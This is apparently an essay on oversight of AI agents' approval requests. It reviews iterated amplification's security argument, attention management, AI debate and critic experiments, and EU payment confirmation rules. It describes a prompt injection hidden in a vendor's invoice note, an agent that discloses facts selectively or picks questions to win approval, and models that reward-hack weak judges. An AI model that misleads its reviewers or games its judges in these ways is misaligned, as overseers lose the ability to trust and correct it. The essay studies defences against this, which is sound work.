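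The low-bandwidth proposal applies to a training method called iterated amplification. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed this method for tasks too complicated for a person to judge directly. A human answers a question with the help of several copies of an AI model, which answer smaller questions. Developers train the model to give the answers that the human and the copies reached together, then repeat the process with the improved model. After many rounds, many copies, each doing a small piece of the work, can oversee a system that no single person could.

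For the invoices, one copy might see only the question "Does [file] obey [instruction]?" The words in brackets stand for material that it can pass on without reading. It asks a second copy what the instruction allows and a third what the first row of the file contains. They answer "totals" and "one supplier's invoice", so the first copy answers "no" without having read the file or the vendor's note.

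### High and low bandwidth

William Saunders, another alignment researcher, pointed out that people discussing this scheme had two different overseers in mind. A high-bandwidth overseer spends between 15 minutes and a day on each input, reading as much of it as time allows, and can look at whatever the copies send back. A low-bandwidth overseer sees only inputs from a finite set, and this limit applies to both the original question and the answers that come back.

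The high-bandwidth version is easier to imagine working, because the overseer can apply common sense to a whole problem. But Saunders concluded that Christiano's case for safety depends mostly on the low-bandwidth version. Someone who finds the high-bandwidth version plausible and the low-bandwidth version safe might wrongly conclude that one scheme is both.

### The security argument

In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano distinguishes two ways a well-meaning overseer could fail. The first is a rare lapse, such as an urge to do harm that strikes on one day in a million. A group can cope with this because two members are unlikely to lapse at the same time. The second is what he calls an attack, a series of messages that makes the reader stop cooperating. For example, a clever argument might convince the overseer to sabotage the project. Extra reviewers don't help against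 an attack, because ten copies of the overseer would all fall for the same argument.

Someone who can read anything could come across any such message, and the number of possible messages grows exponentially with their length. Christiano's remedy is to break every large question into pieces too small to contain an attack. He measures the size of a question Q by how improbable it is:

k(Q) = −log₂ μ(Q)

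Here μ(Q) is the probability that he would produce Q if asked to pick a question at random. With a base-2 logarithm, the result is in bits, and each extra bit halves the probability. The plan can work if the simplest attack is more complex than the questions that nobody can split any further.

Splitting a question doesn't automatically make it simpler. Christiano imagines that half the time he picks his random question by taking another question and choosing one of the N subquestions it leads to. The probability of a subquestion Q′ is then at least

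(total probability of all the questions that lead to Q′) ÷ 2N

If each question has 16 subquestions, Q′ counts as simpler than the original question when the questions that lead to it have a combined probability more than 32 times that of the original. "When did [a] happen?" should pass this test easily, since it could come up in almost any historical inquiry. A subquestion that makes sense only within one particular problem would fail. Christiano is sure this isn't the right definition of complexity and expects someone to find a better one.

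### How small is small enough?

Christiano feels "pretty safe" assuming that 10⁸ random questions (about 27 bits) would not include an attack, and "pretty unsafe" assuming the same of 10³⁰ (about 100 bits). He doesn't know where between those numbers attacks would start to appear.

The lower figure is roughly what a team could test. Someone writing a question every 30 seconds in a normal working week would produce about 200,000 a year, so ten people would produce 2 million. Christiano suspects that people trying to find attacks would succeed 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling, so a year of the team's work would match between 20 million and 2 billion random questions. Even at the fastest rate, they would need about 5 × 10²⁰ years to cover 10³⁰.

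Both figures are guesses about a thoughtful AI researcher or futurist who has been told about every known danger. An office worker without that preparation may be much easier to mislead.

Saunders converted the range into more familiar units. His figures are below, next to a recalculation.

| Type of input | Bits per unit | Saunders | Recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels, each with 16 possible shades of grey | 4 | 6 to 24 | 6 to 24 |
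| Arbitrary words from a vocabulary of 10,000 | 13.3 | 2 to 7 | 2 to 7 |
| Arbitrary lowercase letters | 4.7 | 5 to 20 | 5 to 21 |
| Words of typical English | 11.8 | 10 to 38 | 2 to 8 |

The first three rows are right, apart from one letter. The figure for typical English is too high. Claude Shannon's *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951) estimated 11.82 bits per word from word frequencies, or 2.62 bits per letter. Dividing 26.6 and 99.7 bits by 2.62 gives almost exactly 10 and 38, so Saunders probably used the per-letter figure instead of the per-word one.

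The recalculated figure is too strict because it ignores how context makes the next word easier to guess. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (2026) used a language model to account for context and got a result consistent with about 1 bit per character. At an average of 5.5 characters per word, including the space, the range becomes roughly 5 to 18 words, about half of what Saunders gave.

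Saunders's conversions to pixels and letters include every arbitrary combination, while Christiano was thinking of questions a person would be likely to ask. The limit is on how surprising a message is, and length is only a rough guide to that. A common question of 20 words could be within the lower limit, and six random letters could exceed it.

### The lookup table

If the overseer can receive only a finite number of inputs, someone could show the overseer each one once, record the responses, and use the resulting table from then on. At 30 seconds each, 10⁸ responses would take about 400 working years, which a large company could afford.

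Saunders uses this as a test of what the scheme can do. If an enormous number of clerks could not complete a task by looking up entries in the table, low-bandwidth oversight can't either. The table also illustrates the security benefit most clearly, because other people can inspect its entries before anyone relies on them, and no argument can change an entry. But the human contributes judgement only while writing the table, and nobody considers a real case as a whole.

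Christiano accepts this. He thinks a small table of that kind, used enough times, might form a "core" from which arbitrarily sophisticated reasoning could be built, but he says finding one seems to require a better understanding of intelligence. He gives about even odds that amplification, if it works well, will use a core people understand rather than a messy one learned from humans.

### What gets lost in the pieces

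People know many things they can't explain. A bilingual person can translate a French sentence on reading it, but may be unable to break that skill into steps for people who each see only two words. Christiano credits this example to Wei Dai, a frequent critic of the scheme, and concedes the point. Translations would get worse, and after enough rounds the system might be unable to translate French at all and could only recommend a dictionary.

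He replies that the system could still learn to use outside sources, including human translators. This brings back some of the danger, because those sources might contain attacks, but it keeps the danger away from the process that trains the system.

Dai argued that the loss could extend to the qualities that make the overseer safe. Understanding an ambiguous request, or noticing what a user would object to, may depend on the same kind of unspoken knowledge as translation. An overseer without it would take instructions too literally. If asked to make money, the system might hack into a bank because nobody had mentioned that this was wrong. Learning those qualities from outside experts doesn't obviously help, because large pieces of what they say could contain attacks, and cutting it into small pieces would lose the knowledge again.

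Christiano answered that hacking the bank would be a failure of competence, which he expects even a moderately capable system to avoid. He wants the small core not to work against the user or hide its mistakes, so that people can correct them. This goal is more modest, and meeting it would not guarantee that the system won't hack the bank.

A person who read the vendor's whole note would probably find it odd that an invoice contained instructions to an AI system. A copy that saw only "include all rows" would have no reason to be suspicious, unless another copy had asked who wrote those words and to whom. Splitting the note into small pieces makes it harder to manipulate a reader, but it also makes the manipulation harder to recognise.

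### Who splits the question?

A group can go wrong even if every member answers honestly. Christiano describes a system that asks "What does the user want?" and then "What behavior is best according to those values?" Both questions seem harmless, but if the first answer is slightly wrong, the system will look for the best way to pursue the wrong values and have no reason to let the user correct the mistake. He prefers to ask what the system should do given its best guess about the user's values, which leaves room to check with the user. The overseers therefore need to understand which ways of splitting a question are dangerous, which he thinks will take further theoretical progress.

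Whoever splits a question also chooses which facts anyone will check. An agent that wants approval could divide its request into "Is the auditor on the approved list?", "Is this the expected file name?" and "Is the report due today?" The truthful answer to each is yes, but none of the questions is about the rows. This is another form of selective disclosure, in which the agent selects questions instead of facts.

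In Christiano's scheme, copies trained to imitate the overseer split the questions, and they have no stake in the approval. That is a fair reply as long as the training has worked, but it doesn't help a company that adopts only the proposal's small messages and lets the agent choose them. Christiano and Amodei note that amplification shares features with debate, which also reduces large questions to small ones but lets an opponent influence which ones the judge considers.

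### Would anyone use it?

A safe system achieves little if developers abandon it for a faster one. Some researchers sympathetic to amplification doubt that the low-bandwidth version could compete, because it splits a problem that a person could consider as a whole into a vast number of tiny steps. Christiano hopes that the model would learn to produce in one step the answer that the slow process would have reached, so that the slow process would be needed only during training. He also argues that people who answer small questions can still contribute much more than a programmer could write down as explicit rules.

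Eliezer Yudkowsky criticized the wider scheme in a piece published by MIRI, the research institute he co-founded. He objected that Christiano's answers to one difficulty seemed to make others worse, and he could not find a single consistent version in which everything worked. The choice of bandwidth seems to be an example. Smaller pieces improve security but make the system less knowledgeable and slower. Christiano's estimates don't establish that any size is both safe and sufficient, though one may exist, since the gap between 27 and 100 bits is very large.

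### Withholding information to help the reader

A separate argument for telling people less does not involve hostile messages. In *Attention Management*, Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei (2020) studied an adviser who wants a reader to make good decisions, when processing information takes effort and the reader may ignore some of it. They proved that showing everything is always best if and only if there is one issue. With several issues, the adviser can sometimes get a better decision by withholding some information so that the reader pays attention to the rest.

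"One issue" means a question with only two possible answers, such as whether report.csv contains raw rows. If that is the only uncertainty, the adviser should show everything relevant to it. If there is a third possibility, the reader has to choose which distinctions are worth the effort, and may choose badly from the adviser's point of view.

A follow-up, *Optimal Attention Management* (2020), has a model with three possibilities, simple enough to work through by hand. Suppose report.csv is equally likely to be bad (raw rows, value −1), doubtful (totals with supplier names, value 0) or good (totals only, value 1). The reader reads the briefing and rates the file between −1 and 1. The error is the squared difference between the rating and the true value. The effort of reading is κ times the squared distance between the reader's probabilities before and after reading, with κ = 1 here. The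 reader wants to keep error plus effort low, but the adviser cares only about error.

If the adviser shows everything, the reader could eliminate the error by reading it all, but that would take 2/3 of a unit of effort. The reader does better by skimming. A reader who skims with the least effort separates good files from bad ones but never identifies a doubtful file. The reader takes a doubtful file for probably good half the time and probably bad the other half, so the ratings are always 2/3 or −2/3.

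If the adviser instead reveals only whether the file is bad, the reader finds it worthwhile to absorb the whole message. The reader then rates bad files −1 and all others 1/2.

| | Everything shown | Only "bad" or "not bad" |
|---|---|---|
| Average error | 2/9 (0.22) | 1/6 (0.17) |
| Reading effort | 2/9 (0.22) | 1/3 (0.33) |
| Error plus effort | 4/9 (0.44) | 1/2 (0.50) |

The error falls by a quarter even though the reader gets less information. The reader preferred to skim in a way that relied on sometimes distinguishing good files from doubtful ones, and the shorter briefing makes that impossible. The one distinction the reader can still make affects the rating enough to be worth learning properly.

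But the reader also works harder and would have preferred the full briefing. The adviser gains because, in the model, the reader's effort doesn't count against the adviser. An employer might accept this arrangement to protect suppliers whose data is at risk, but it is harder to justify for someone supervising their own calendar.

The result also depends on κ, which measures how much effort attention takes. In this example, withholding information helps only when κ is between 0.5 and 2. At 0.5 or below, the adviser should show everything, and above 2 the reader ignores whatever the adviser provides. When κ is between 0.5 and about 0.86, the best policy is to describe some good and some bad files as doubtful. The reader knows the adviser does this, but a company would have trouble defending a screen that sometimes deliberately called a file of raw invoices "doubtful".

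This is a theorem about an idealised reader, not an experiment. It shows that a well-meaning adviser can have a good reason to leave out something true and relevant, but not which facts to cut from a particular briefing. A designer also can't look up a reviewer's κ.

### What each argument implies for an approval request

Christiano's argument concerns how many different messages a hostile party could show the reader. Quoting the user's own instruction, even at length, doesn't increase that number because the attacker can't change the quotation, but a short sentence written by the agent increases it a lot. At 1 bit per character, a 50-word justification carries about 275 bits, so it is one of roughly 10⁸³ possible messages, far more than Christiano considers safe.

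An approval screen could replace the agent's sentences with fields that each accept a few fixed values, such as the type of contents, the type of recipient and whether the user can undo the action. Five fields with eight values each allow 32,768 possible screens, or 15 bits of information. Testers could check a good share of these for misleading combinations before any reviewer saw one. The screen would also need to replace file names with fixed values, since an attacker might name a file "approved-by-legal.csv".

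A small message can still lead to a bad decision. "Send report.csv to the auditor?" has 31 characters, or about 31 bits at one bit per character, which is close to the figure Christiano considers safe. The message is unlikely to corrupt anyone, but it doesn't mention the raw rows. In his scheme, other copies would have asked about them in subquestions. A company that adopts the small messages without the subquestions loses the part of the scheme that makes up for the missing information.

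Putting all the subquestions to a human reviewer would not work either, because a person who already receives 200 requests a day gets tired and used to approving, unlike copies of a model. Software would have to ask most of the small questions and report the answers that matter.

The argument about attention supports shortening the text only when the reviewer is short of time. A reviewer with one decision to make and plenty of time should see everything relevant, but a reviewer with less time may decide better if the screen leaves out true but minor facts, such as the time at which the agent matched the ledger, even if those facts come from a completely trustworthy log.

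The two arguments can also lead to opposite conclusions about the same item. The agent's one-sentence reason for sending the file takes little attention to read, but it gives an attacker a way to reach the reviewer. The full log from a separate recorder takes much more attention but is less open to attack, although it could still carry one if it quotes the vendor's note.

They differ on the "details" link as well. In the attention model, the reader chooses from everything the adviser makes available, so a link to the full log would count as showing everything and could lead the reader to skim again. In practice, a log behind a link probably distracts people less than one on the main screen. The link is also worth keeping because the model assumes the adviser is never wrong, but a real summary may be wrong.

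Both arguments assume that whoever shortens the briefing wants a good decision. *Attention Manipulation* (2017) finds that sellers who have to tell the truth can still effectively hide unwelcome facts. An agent that decides what to omit "to save the reviewer's time" could do the same. Someone who gains nothing from the approval should therefore set the rule for what to leave out.

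## Debate and critique: letting an opponent check the briefing

If an agent chooses what to leave out, an opponent could put it back. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training AI systems to argue against each other in front of a human judge who knows less than either of them. Their game has four steps:

1. Both systems see a question or a proposed action.
2. Each system states its answer.
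3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and decides which system gave the most true and useful information.

Only one system can win the debate, so each gains by exposing what the other left out. In Irving and colleagues' example, two systems, Alice and Bob, debate where the judge should go on vacation. Alice suggests Alaska, and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge might have felt sure after any of these statements and been wrong. The debate ends when one side has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind.

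A debate can be short because it follows a single line of argument. In a debate about where to go on vacation, nobody has to list the beaches, the summer temperatures in Alaska and the case for Hawaii. Irving and colleagues compare debate to the board game Go, where an amateur can't name the best move but can see which of two professionals won.

The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues say this is an empirical question whose answer could vary by setting. The evidence also has to be impossible to fake. Two systems can't usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if the judge never sees the coin.

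### Checking a total without adding it up

Debate can also settle questions that are too large for the judge to check directly. Suppose the agent claims to have added up 4,096 invoices correctly. It states the total and a subtotal for each half of the invoices, and the judge checks that the subtotals add up to the total. If they do but the total is wrong, at least one subtotal must be wrong too, so the opponent picks that half and the agent splits it again. After 12 rounds they disagree about a single invoice, so the judge only has to do 12 additions and read that invoice.

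Irving and colleagues use the same method to count prime numbers. They prove that, if both sides play perfectly, a judge with limited computing time can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes.

However, human judges make mistakes, so *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) bases its guarantees on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. A reviewer who got one addition in 20 wrong would have a 54% chance of doing all 12 correctly, so software should do the additions and leave the person to open the invoice.

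### One adviser with an assigned answer

Researchers usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single expert argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time. The judge can question the expert but hears from nobody else. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* notes that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in the same position as this judge. A reviewer who reads an agent's justification for its own request is too.

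The comparison is slightly unfair to agents, since nobody assigns them a bad action half the time. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested a closer equivalent, "open consultancy", in which the consultant chooses which answer to defend. The judges, which were weaker AI models, found the consultant equally convincing whether its answer was right or wrong. If the same happened in an approval system, reviewers would approve unsafe and legitimate actions at the same rate, and would be no better than chance at telling them apart.

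When an opponent argued against the chosen answer, the judges did a bit worse if that answer was right and a lot better if it was wrong. That would be a good trade for an irreversible action, but perhaps not for adding a calendar entry.

### When competition brings out the facts

Economists had already studied whether competition makes interested parties reveal what they know. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) considers a decision-maker who hears from parties that can prove what they say. A decision-maker who knows the subject and the parties' motives may not need competition, because they can treat silence as suspicious. Competition is not generally enough for someone without that knowledge, but it can substitute for it if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. In the invoice case, a party that gains from refusals could bring up the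 vendor's note without being asked.

In the single-adviser model, the agent's check passed 60 of 100 actions, of which 30 were safe, just enough for the reviewer to approve all 60. A critic that gains from every refusal and can run its own checks could prove that one of those 30 is safe. Only 29 of the other 59 are safe, so each is slightly less than 50% likely to be safe, and the reviewer would refuse all 59. The agent would then do better to prove that those 29 are safe as well. One side or the other can gain by revealing more until the reviewer knows everything, approves the 30 safe actions and refuses the other 70.

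Gentzkow and Kamenica (2016), in *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces*, prove a general version of this. Under a technical condition on the parties' preferences, full disclosure is the only stable outcome when their interests are directly opposed and each can run any test and prove what it found.

Competition can also reduce the information people receive. Gentzkow and Kamenica's *Competition in Persuasion* (2011) gives an example in which two companies sell drugs that each have a 20% chance of working well for a given patient. Half the patients buy whichever drug looks better, and half buy only a drug that is more than 50% likely to work. If both companies publish tests that show whom their drug helps, each sells to 34% of patients. If neither does, each sells to 25%. But if only one publishes, it sells to 20% and its rival sells to 40%. Neither company therefore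 publishes, even though both would sell more if both did.

The problem disappears if each company can also test the other's drug, because each would publish its rival's results. In general, competition can't reduce the information revealed, whatever the parties want, if each party can reveal alone anything they could all reveal together. A critic of approval requests therefore needs access to the log and the file. If it can see only the agent's paragraph, it is like a drug company that can't test its rival's product. Two agents proposing rival plans might both leave out the risks if each can report only on its own plan.

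Gentzkow and Kamenica also assume that information takes no resources to produce and that neither side can drown out the other with useless messages, though this is easy to do when the reviewer is tired.

Wu and Ye (2021), in *Competition in Persuasion*, tested this with real people, starting from the same 30% chance. A box held three red balls and seven blue ones. One player earned money if a receiver guessed that the chosen ball was red. That player could pick an accurate detector, a biased detector that also reported red for a fifth of the blue balls, or no detector. A second player, who earned money if the receiver guessed blue, then picked from similar detectors biased toward blue.

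In theory, the first player should pick the accurate detector. Adding the second player gave the receiver significantly more information, but much less than full information, and first players still preferred the biased detector. It earned them about as much as the accurate one, because the second player and the receiver didn't always punish its use when they could.

### Experiments with human judges

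The first clear success for debate came from an experiment with human debaters. For *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) recruited 19 people, most of them from New York University's debate team. The judge had to choose between two answers to a hard question about a science-fiction story without reading the story. The debaters had the full text and could show short quotations, which the software marked as genuine.

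Judges chose correctly in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. Debates were also about a third shorter and revealed only 3.5% of the story on average. Consultants who argued for a wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time. In 52% of the consultancies where the judge chose wrongly, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from a dishonest consultant.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used similar questions with AI debaters and limited each transcript to 900 words. Human judges got 88% right with debate, 78% with consultancy and 60% with no help. In earlier work, people who could read the whole story scored about 89%. Khan and colleagues selected 21 judges from 30 after a training period, so ordinary reviewers might do worse.

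They also made the AI debaters more persuasive by generating several arguments and keeping the one that another model rated most likely to be preferred by a judge. This made AI judges more accurate in debates but less accurate in consultancies. If the same holds for approvals, training agents to win approval does more harm when no opponent argues against them.

The judges in these experiments had no opinion about the stories beforehand. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) instead used claims about COVID-19 and recruited 34 people with mainstream views and 34 sceptics. Each person judged several claims true or false before and after three rounds with either two AI debaters or one consultant.

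In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) collected 507 human decisions on little-known scientific and technical developments, such as supersonic aircraft. The debaters were copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each limited to 100 words per turn.

| Experiment | Before or without help | After consultancy | After debate |
|---|---|---|---|
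| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | about 50% | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 debaters | about 50% | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues | 61% (consultancy), 63% (debate) | 60% | 70% |
| Carro and colleagues | 51% (consultancy), 41% (debate) | 49% | 58% |

Rahman and colleagues' data can be used to calculate rough equivalents of the two approval rates for consultancy. Judges ended up accepting the consultant's claim in 84% of the sessions where it was right and 63% of those where it was wrong. In 140 sessions, a judge began with the correct answer and then heard a consultant argue for the wrong one. The judge gave up the correct answer in about half of these.

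The newest result is weaker than its title suggests. The group that read debates improved by 16 points to 58%, but it started below 50%, so guessing the second time would also have raised its score to about 50%. The percentages imply groups of 92 and 80 people. With groups that small, chance could easily produce the final nine-point gap between debate and consultancy, and 58% is not clearly better than guessing.

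Combining several judges' votes helped more. Carro and colleagues took votes among small groups of people who had read the debates, and the groups' accuracy rose from 43% to 63%. Discussing the debates afterwards didn't change people's accuracy.

### Where debate made no difference

GPT-4 debated poorly in 2023. Judges were no more accurate after its debates than after its consultancies, partly because it quoted little evidence and often repeated quotations. It was also unconvincing as a consultant arguing for the wrong answer, when judges were right 87% of the time, compared with 74% when it argued for the right one. More recent models are better at debating and at arguing for wrong answers, so these results are weak evidence about today's agents.

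Prior beliefs matter too. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, debate beat consultancy by 15 points among people with mainstream views. Among sceptics the difference was only 5 points and not statistically significant.

For approval screens, the more important comparison is between debate and direct access to the evidence. Kenton and colleagues used AI judges on nine sets of questions. When only the debaters could see the relevant article, judges did better with debate than with neither the debate nor the article, but no better than when they read the article themselves. When judges could see everything the debaters saw, debate gave them little or no advantage over answering directly.

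A button that opens report.csv at its first rows may therefore be better than any argument about the file. Debate is more useful when the evidence is too long to read, like a log of several hundred steps. A reviewer who could read the log but won't is in much the same position as a judge who isn't allowed to see the story, although these experiments didn't test reviewers like that.

Replacing the human judge with a weaker model is risky. In Carro and colleagues' tests without implanted beliefs, reading debates raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% but lowered the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72% to 48%.

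### A single critique

Checking a briefing before approval may not require a full debate. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one model solved a programming task or visual puzzle, another model, the critic, said whether it agreed, and a weaker model judged the solution. Removing all the rebuttals made no measurable difference, so one independent critique provided most of the benefit of debate with less computation.

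With a critic, judges in three of five model pairings endorsed wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected correct ones about as often as before. The critic helped only if it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked its claims. In the other two pairings, judges checked far less once a critic had spoken and treated its disagreement as one more opinion to summarise. Human reviewers might well respond to a critic in the same way.

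In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained models to criticise summaries of texts. The critiques helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed, including flaws in summaries that people had written to mislead. Such a summary is very close to a briefing that discloses facts selectively. The researchers also found signs that models can detect some flaws that their critiques leave out.

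*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) found that AI critics caught more bugs than paid human reviewers. But the critics also reported bugs that didn't exist, which could lead a person into a mistake they would not have made alone. People working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic did alone, and reported fewer false ones.

AI critics can invent convincing faults. *CoCoReviewBench* (2026) describes AI systems that reviewed research papers and made confident, specific criticisms of figures they had never received.

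In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71 and the worst caught 30. Every system missed the same seven errors, all of which Litvak had made by deleting information rather than inserting a mistake. This is worrying because the only fault in the agent's paragraph about the invoices is also an omission. A critic of approval requests has an advantage over these reviewers if it can compare the briefing with the log, which still contains the missing fact.

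Litvak didn't measure false alarms, which matter a lot when most requests are fine. Suppose a critic catches 71% of bad requests and wrongly objects to 5% of good ones. If 100 of 10,000 requests are bad, it raises 71 justified objections and 495 mistaken ones. Only about one objection in eight is right, so a reviewer could soon learn to ignore them all.

The way developers reward the critic can make this worse. A critic rewarded for refusals has the opposite bias to an agent rewarded for approvals. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports an experiment on mathematics problems with a weaker AI model as the judge. A model trained without a critic quickly learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, and adding a critic prevented this. But without limits on the model and the critic, the critic can learn to exploit the judge instead. Rewarding a critic for objections that hold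 up on inspection would be safer than rewarding it for refusals.

### Arguments too tangled to refute

Some false arguments are easier to make than to refute. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) uses prime numbers as an example. Suppose a system claims that a huge number is prime, and splits this into many smaller claims that no factor lies in a particular range. Quick tests can show that a number isn't prime without finding its factors, so the opponent may know that one of the smaller claims is false. But working out which one could take far too long. The first system may not know either, so the opponent can't catch it in a specific lie.

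Prover-estimator debate makes the opponent's job easier by requiring it only to estimate how likely each step is to be true, not to name the false one. The first system then has to challenge those estimates. Suppose the opponent gives each of 100 steps a 99% chance of being true. If the steps are independent, the chance that all of them are true is only about 37%, so the judge shouldn't accept the conclusion. The first system can't easily show that an estimate is wrong, because it can't locate the flaw.

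This is a mathematical result about AI systems, and a human reviewer would struggle to follow such an exchange. The invoice case doesn't require one, because anyone can point to a raw row, but a request to approve 4,000 lines of new code might. If a critic can neither confirm nor refute the agent's justification, it should be able to report "could not verify", and the reviewer can then ask for a smaller change.

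### Opponents with the same blind spots

A critic built on the same model as the agent may miss whatever the agent missed. In Litvak's test, other systems caught 22 of the 29 errors that the best system missed, so using several different models helps a lot.

Carro and colleagues found another advantage of mixing models when they had groups of AI judges discuss a debate. In groups of seven copies of one model, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer 16.5% of the time and corrected a wrong one 8.6% of the time. In groups with a mix of models, they corrected wrong answers more often than they gave up correct ones (27.8% versus 11.1%).

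Different models can still fall for the same prompt injection if the log quotes the vendor's note. But the critic needs only the user's message and the file to find the violation, so software could withhold the text of outside documents and record only that the agent had read one. The critic would then not see why the raw rows were included, but it would still see the rows. This reduces the risk without removing it, because an attacker could still hide instructions in the invoices.

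### More text for a tired reviewer

Debates take time to read. Rahman and colleagues' participants needed about 11 minutes per claim, and at that rate 200 requests would take almost 37 hours. Judges also miss things. Michael and colleagues found that in 38% of the human debates that ended in a mistake, the judge hadn't noticed a clear argument from the honest debater.

The reviewer doesn't have to read the whole exchange. Software can run the critique in the background and show the reviewer only the objections that the agent's reply fails to answer. In Khan and colleagues' study, judges were as accurate with a fixed transcript as when they could question the debaters, so leaving out the conversation may lose little.

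### Two sides when one is plainly right

A debate gives both sides equal space even when one has no good argument. If 99% of requests are fine, a critic that must always object will be wrong 99 times in 100, and its objections may still sound reasonable. Khan and colleagues' judges were wrong in 12% of debates in which the two answers were equally likely to be correct. Out of 10,000 requests, 9,900 would be fine, and a reviewer who made mistakes on those at the same rate would refuse almost 1,200 of them.

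It therefore makes sense to let the critic agree, as Elasky and colleagues did. But "no objection found" can make the reviewer too confident, as a green tick can. It would be better to list what the critic did and did not examine: "Compared your message with the first 500 rows. Did not open the other attachments."

In 2023, the computer scientist Tim Miller proposed a different solution called "evaluative AI". He argued that decision aids should show the evidence for and against each option a person is considering, instead of recommending an answer to accept or reject. The person would then have to weigh the evidence, and might notice that it was weak on both sides.

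For report.csv, the evidence in favour would include the auditor's place on the approved list and the match with the ledger. The evidence against would be the words "summary totals only" next to a raw row. This format seems best for real choices, such as whether to approve an agent's proposal to book the more expensive of two hotels. It takes more effort than a recommendation, and someone still has to select the evidence. Five minor points in favour can also look stronger than one decisive point against, so a screen should put the most important item on each side first instead of filling both columns.

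### What a check on the invoices would cost

Suppose that, before the approval screen appears, software sends the request about report.csv to a critic, a model from a different developer. The critic receives the user's original message, the recorder's log without the text of outside documents, and permission to read the file. It doesn't see the agent's paragraph. It must give the strongest true reason to refuse, in no more than 30 words and citing a row or log entry, or say that it found none.

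The opponent might write: "You asked for summary totals only. Rows 2 to 340 of report.csv are individual invoices." Ordinary software confirms that the quoted words are in the user's message and displays row 2 below the objection. An invented quotation or row would fail this check and never reach the reviewer, but an irrelevant objection could still pass.

The agent then gets one reply of the same length, perhaps "The auditor can use the rows to confirm the totals." That may be true, but the agent hasn't denied that the rows are there. The reviewer can see the problem in about ten seconds.

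Alternatively, the software could send the objection back to the agent first. The agent could replace the file with one that contains only totals, so the reviewer would receive a request that deserves approval. This saves an interruption, but repeated attempts would also let an agent find a flawed version that the critic misses. The screen should therefore show how many earlier versions the critic rejected.

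The computing cost is small. If the critic reads 30,000 tokens (pieces of words) at an assumed price of $3 per million, each check costs 9 cents, or $18 a day for 200 checks. With the error rates assumed earlier and two bad requests among the 200, the critic would raise about 11 objections. The reviewer would spend less than six minutes on them, at 30 seconds each.

Most of those objections would be mistaken, but they would still be worth reading because an objection raises the chance that a request is bad from 1% to about 12.5%. If the reviewer would lose two hours to a bad approval, it is worth spending up to 15 minutes on a check that always reveals the problem, compared with 72 seconds before the objection.

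When the critic raises no objection, the chance of a problem falls to 0.3%, and the same check is worth only 22 seconds of the reviewer's time. Reviewers would have good reason to approve these requests almost automatically, yet 29 of every 100 bad requests would be among them. For transfers of confidential files, a company could require the reviewer to open the file even when the critic has found nothing.

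## Fixed contents for an approval: payment law and agent mandates

Unlike a critic, which can raise a different point about every request, a standardized briefing gives the reviewer the same few facts each time, regardless of what the system asking for approval would otherwise include. Most people in the European Union have used such a briefing, because payment law specifies what customers must see before they confirm an online payment.

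### Amount and payee

Article 5 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) sets out a rule known as dynamic linking. Suppose a customer tells her bank to pay €420 to a plumber. The bank makes her prove her identity in at least two ways, for example with her phone and her fingerprint, which produces a code that works once. Before she confirms, the bank must make her aware of the amount and the payee. The code is valid only for that amount and payee, so it stops working if malware changes either.

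The bank must also protect what the screen displays. Otherwise malware could show the plumber's name while the customer confirmed a payment to someone else. The regulation lets the bank choose the technology, and the European Banking Authority (EBA) has confirmed that the code doesn't have to come from the customer's own device.

Two facts are enough because they describe nearly everything a bank transfer does. The customer already has both on the plumber's bill, so she can check them in a few seconds. The facts also come from the bank that will move the money rather than from someone who wants her to approve the payment.

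Dynamic linking protects a correct instruction from later tampering, but it can't help if the instruction was already wrong. A fraudster might email the customer a copy of the plumber's bill with a different account number. The screen would then show exactly the amount and payee she agreed to. Victims in the UK lost about £450 million in 2024 to scams in which they approved the payment themselves, according to UK Finance, the banking industry's trade association. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have also had to check whether the payee's name matches the account number, which adds a third fact to the amount and payee. The check exposes the doctored bill, but not a fake investment company whose account is in its own name.

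Two fields also work less well when a company pays many people at once. EBA's *Dynamic linking for batch transactions* records a question about whether the payer must be made aware of every payee. For a batch, the regulation ties the code to the total amount and the specified payees. On that wording, moving €1,000 from one employee's wages to another's would change neither, so a batch could get a weaker check than a single payment.

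The regulation also lets banks skip the check in some cases:

- For online payments of up to €30, the bank can skip it until the customer has made five in a row or spent €100, depending on which limit the bank applies.
- The customer can put a payee on a trusted list, but has to pass the full check to do so.
- A series of payments needs the full check only once if the amount and payee stay the same.

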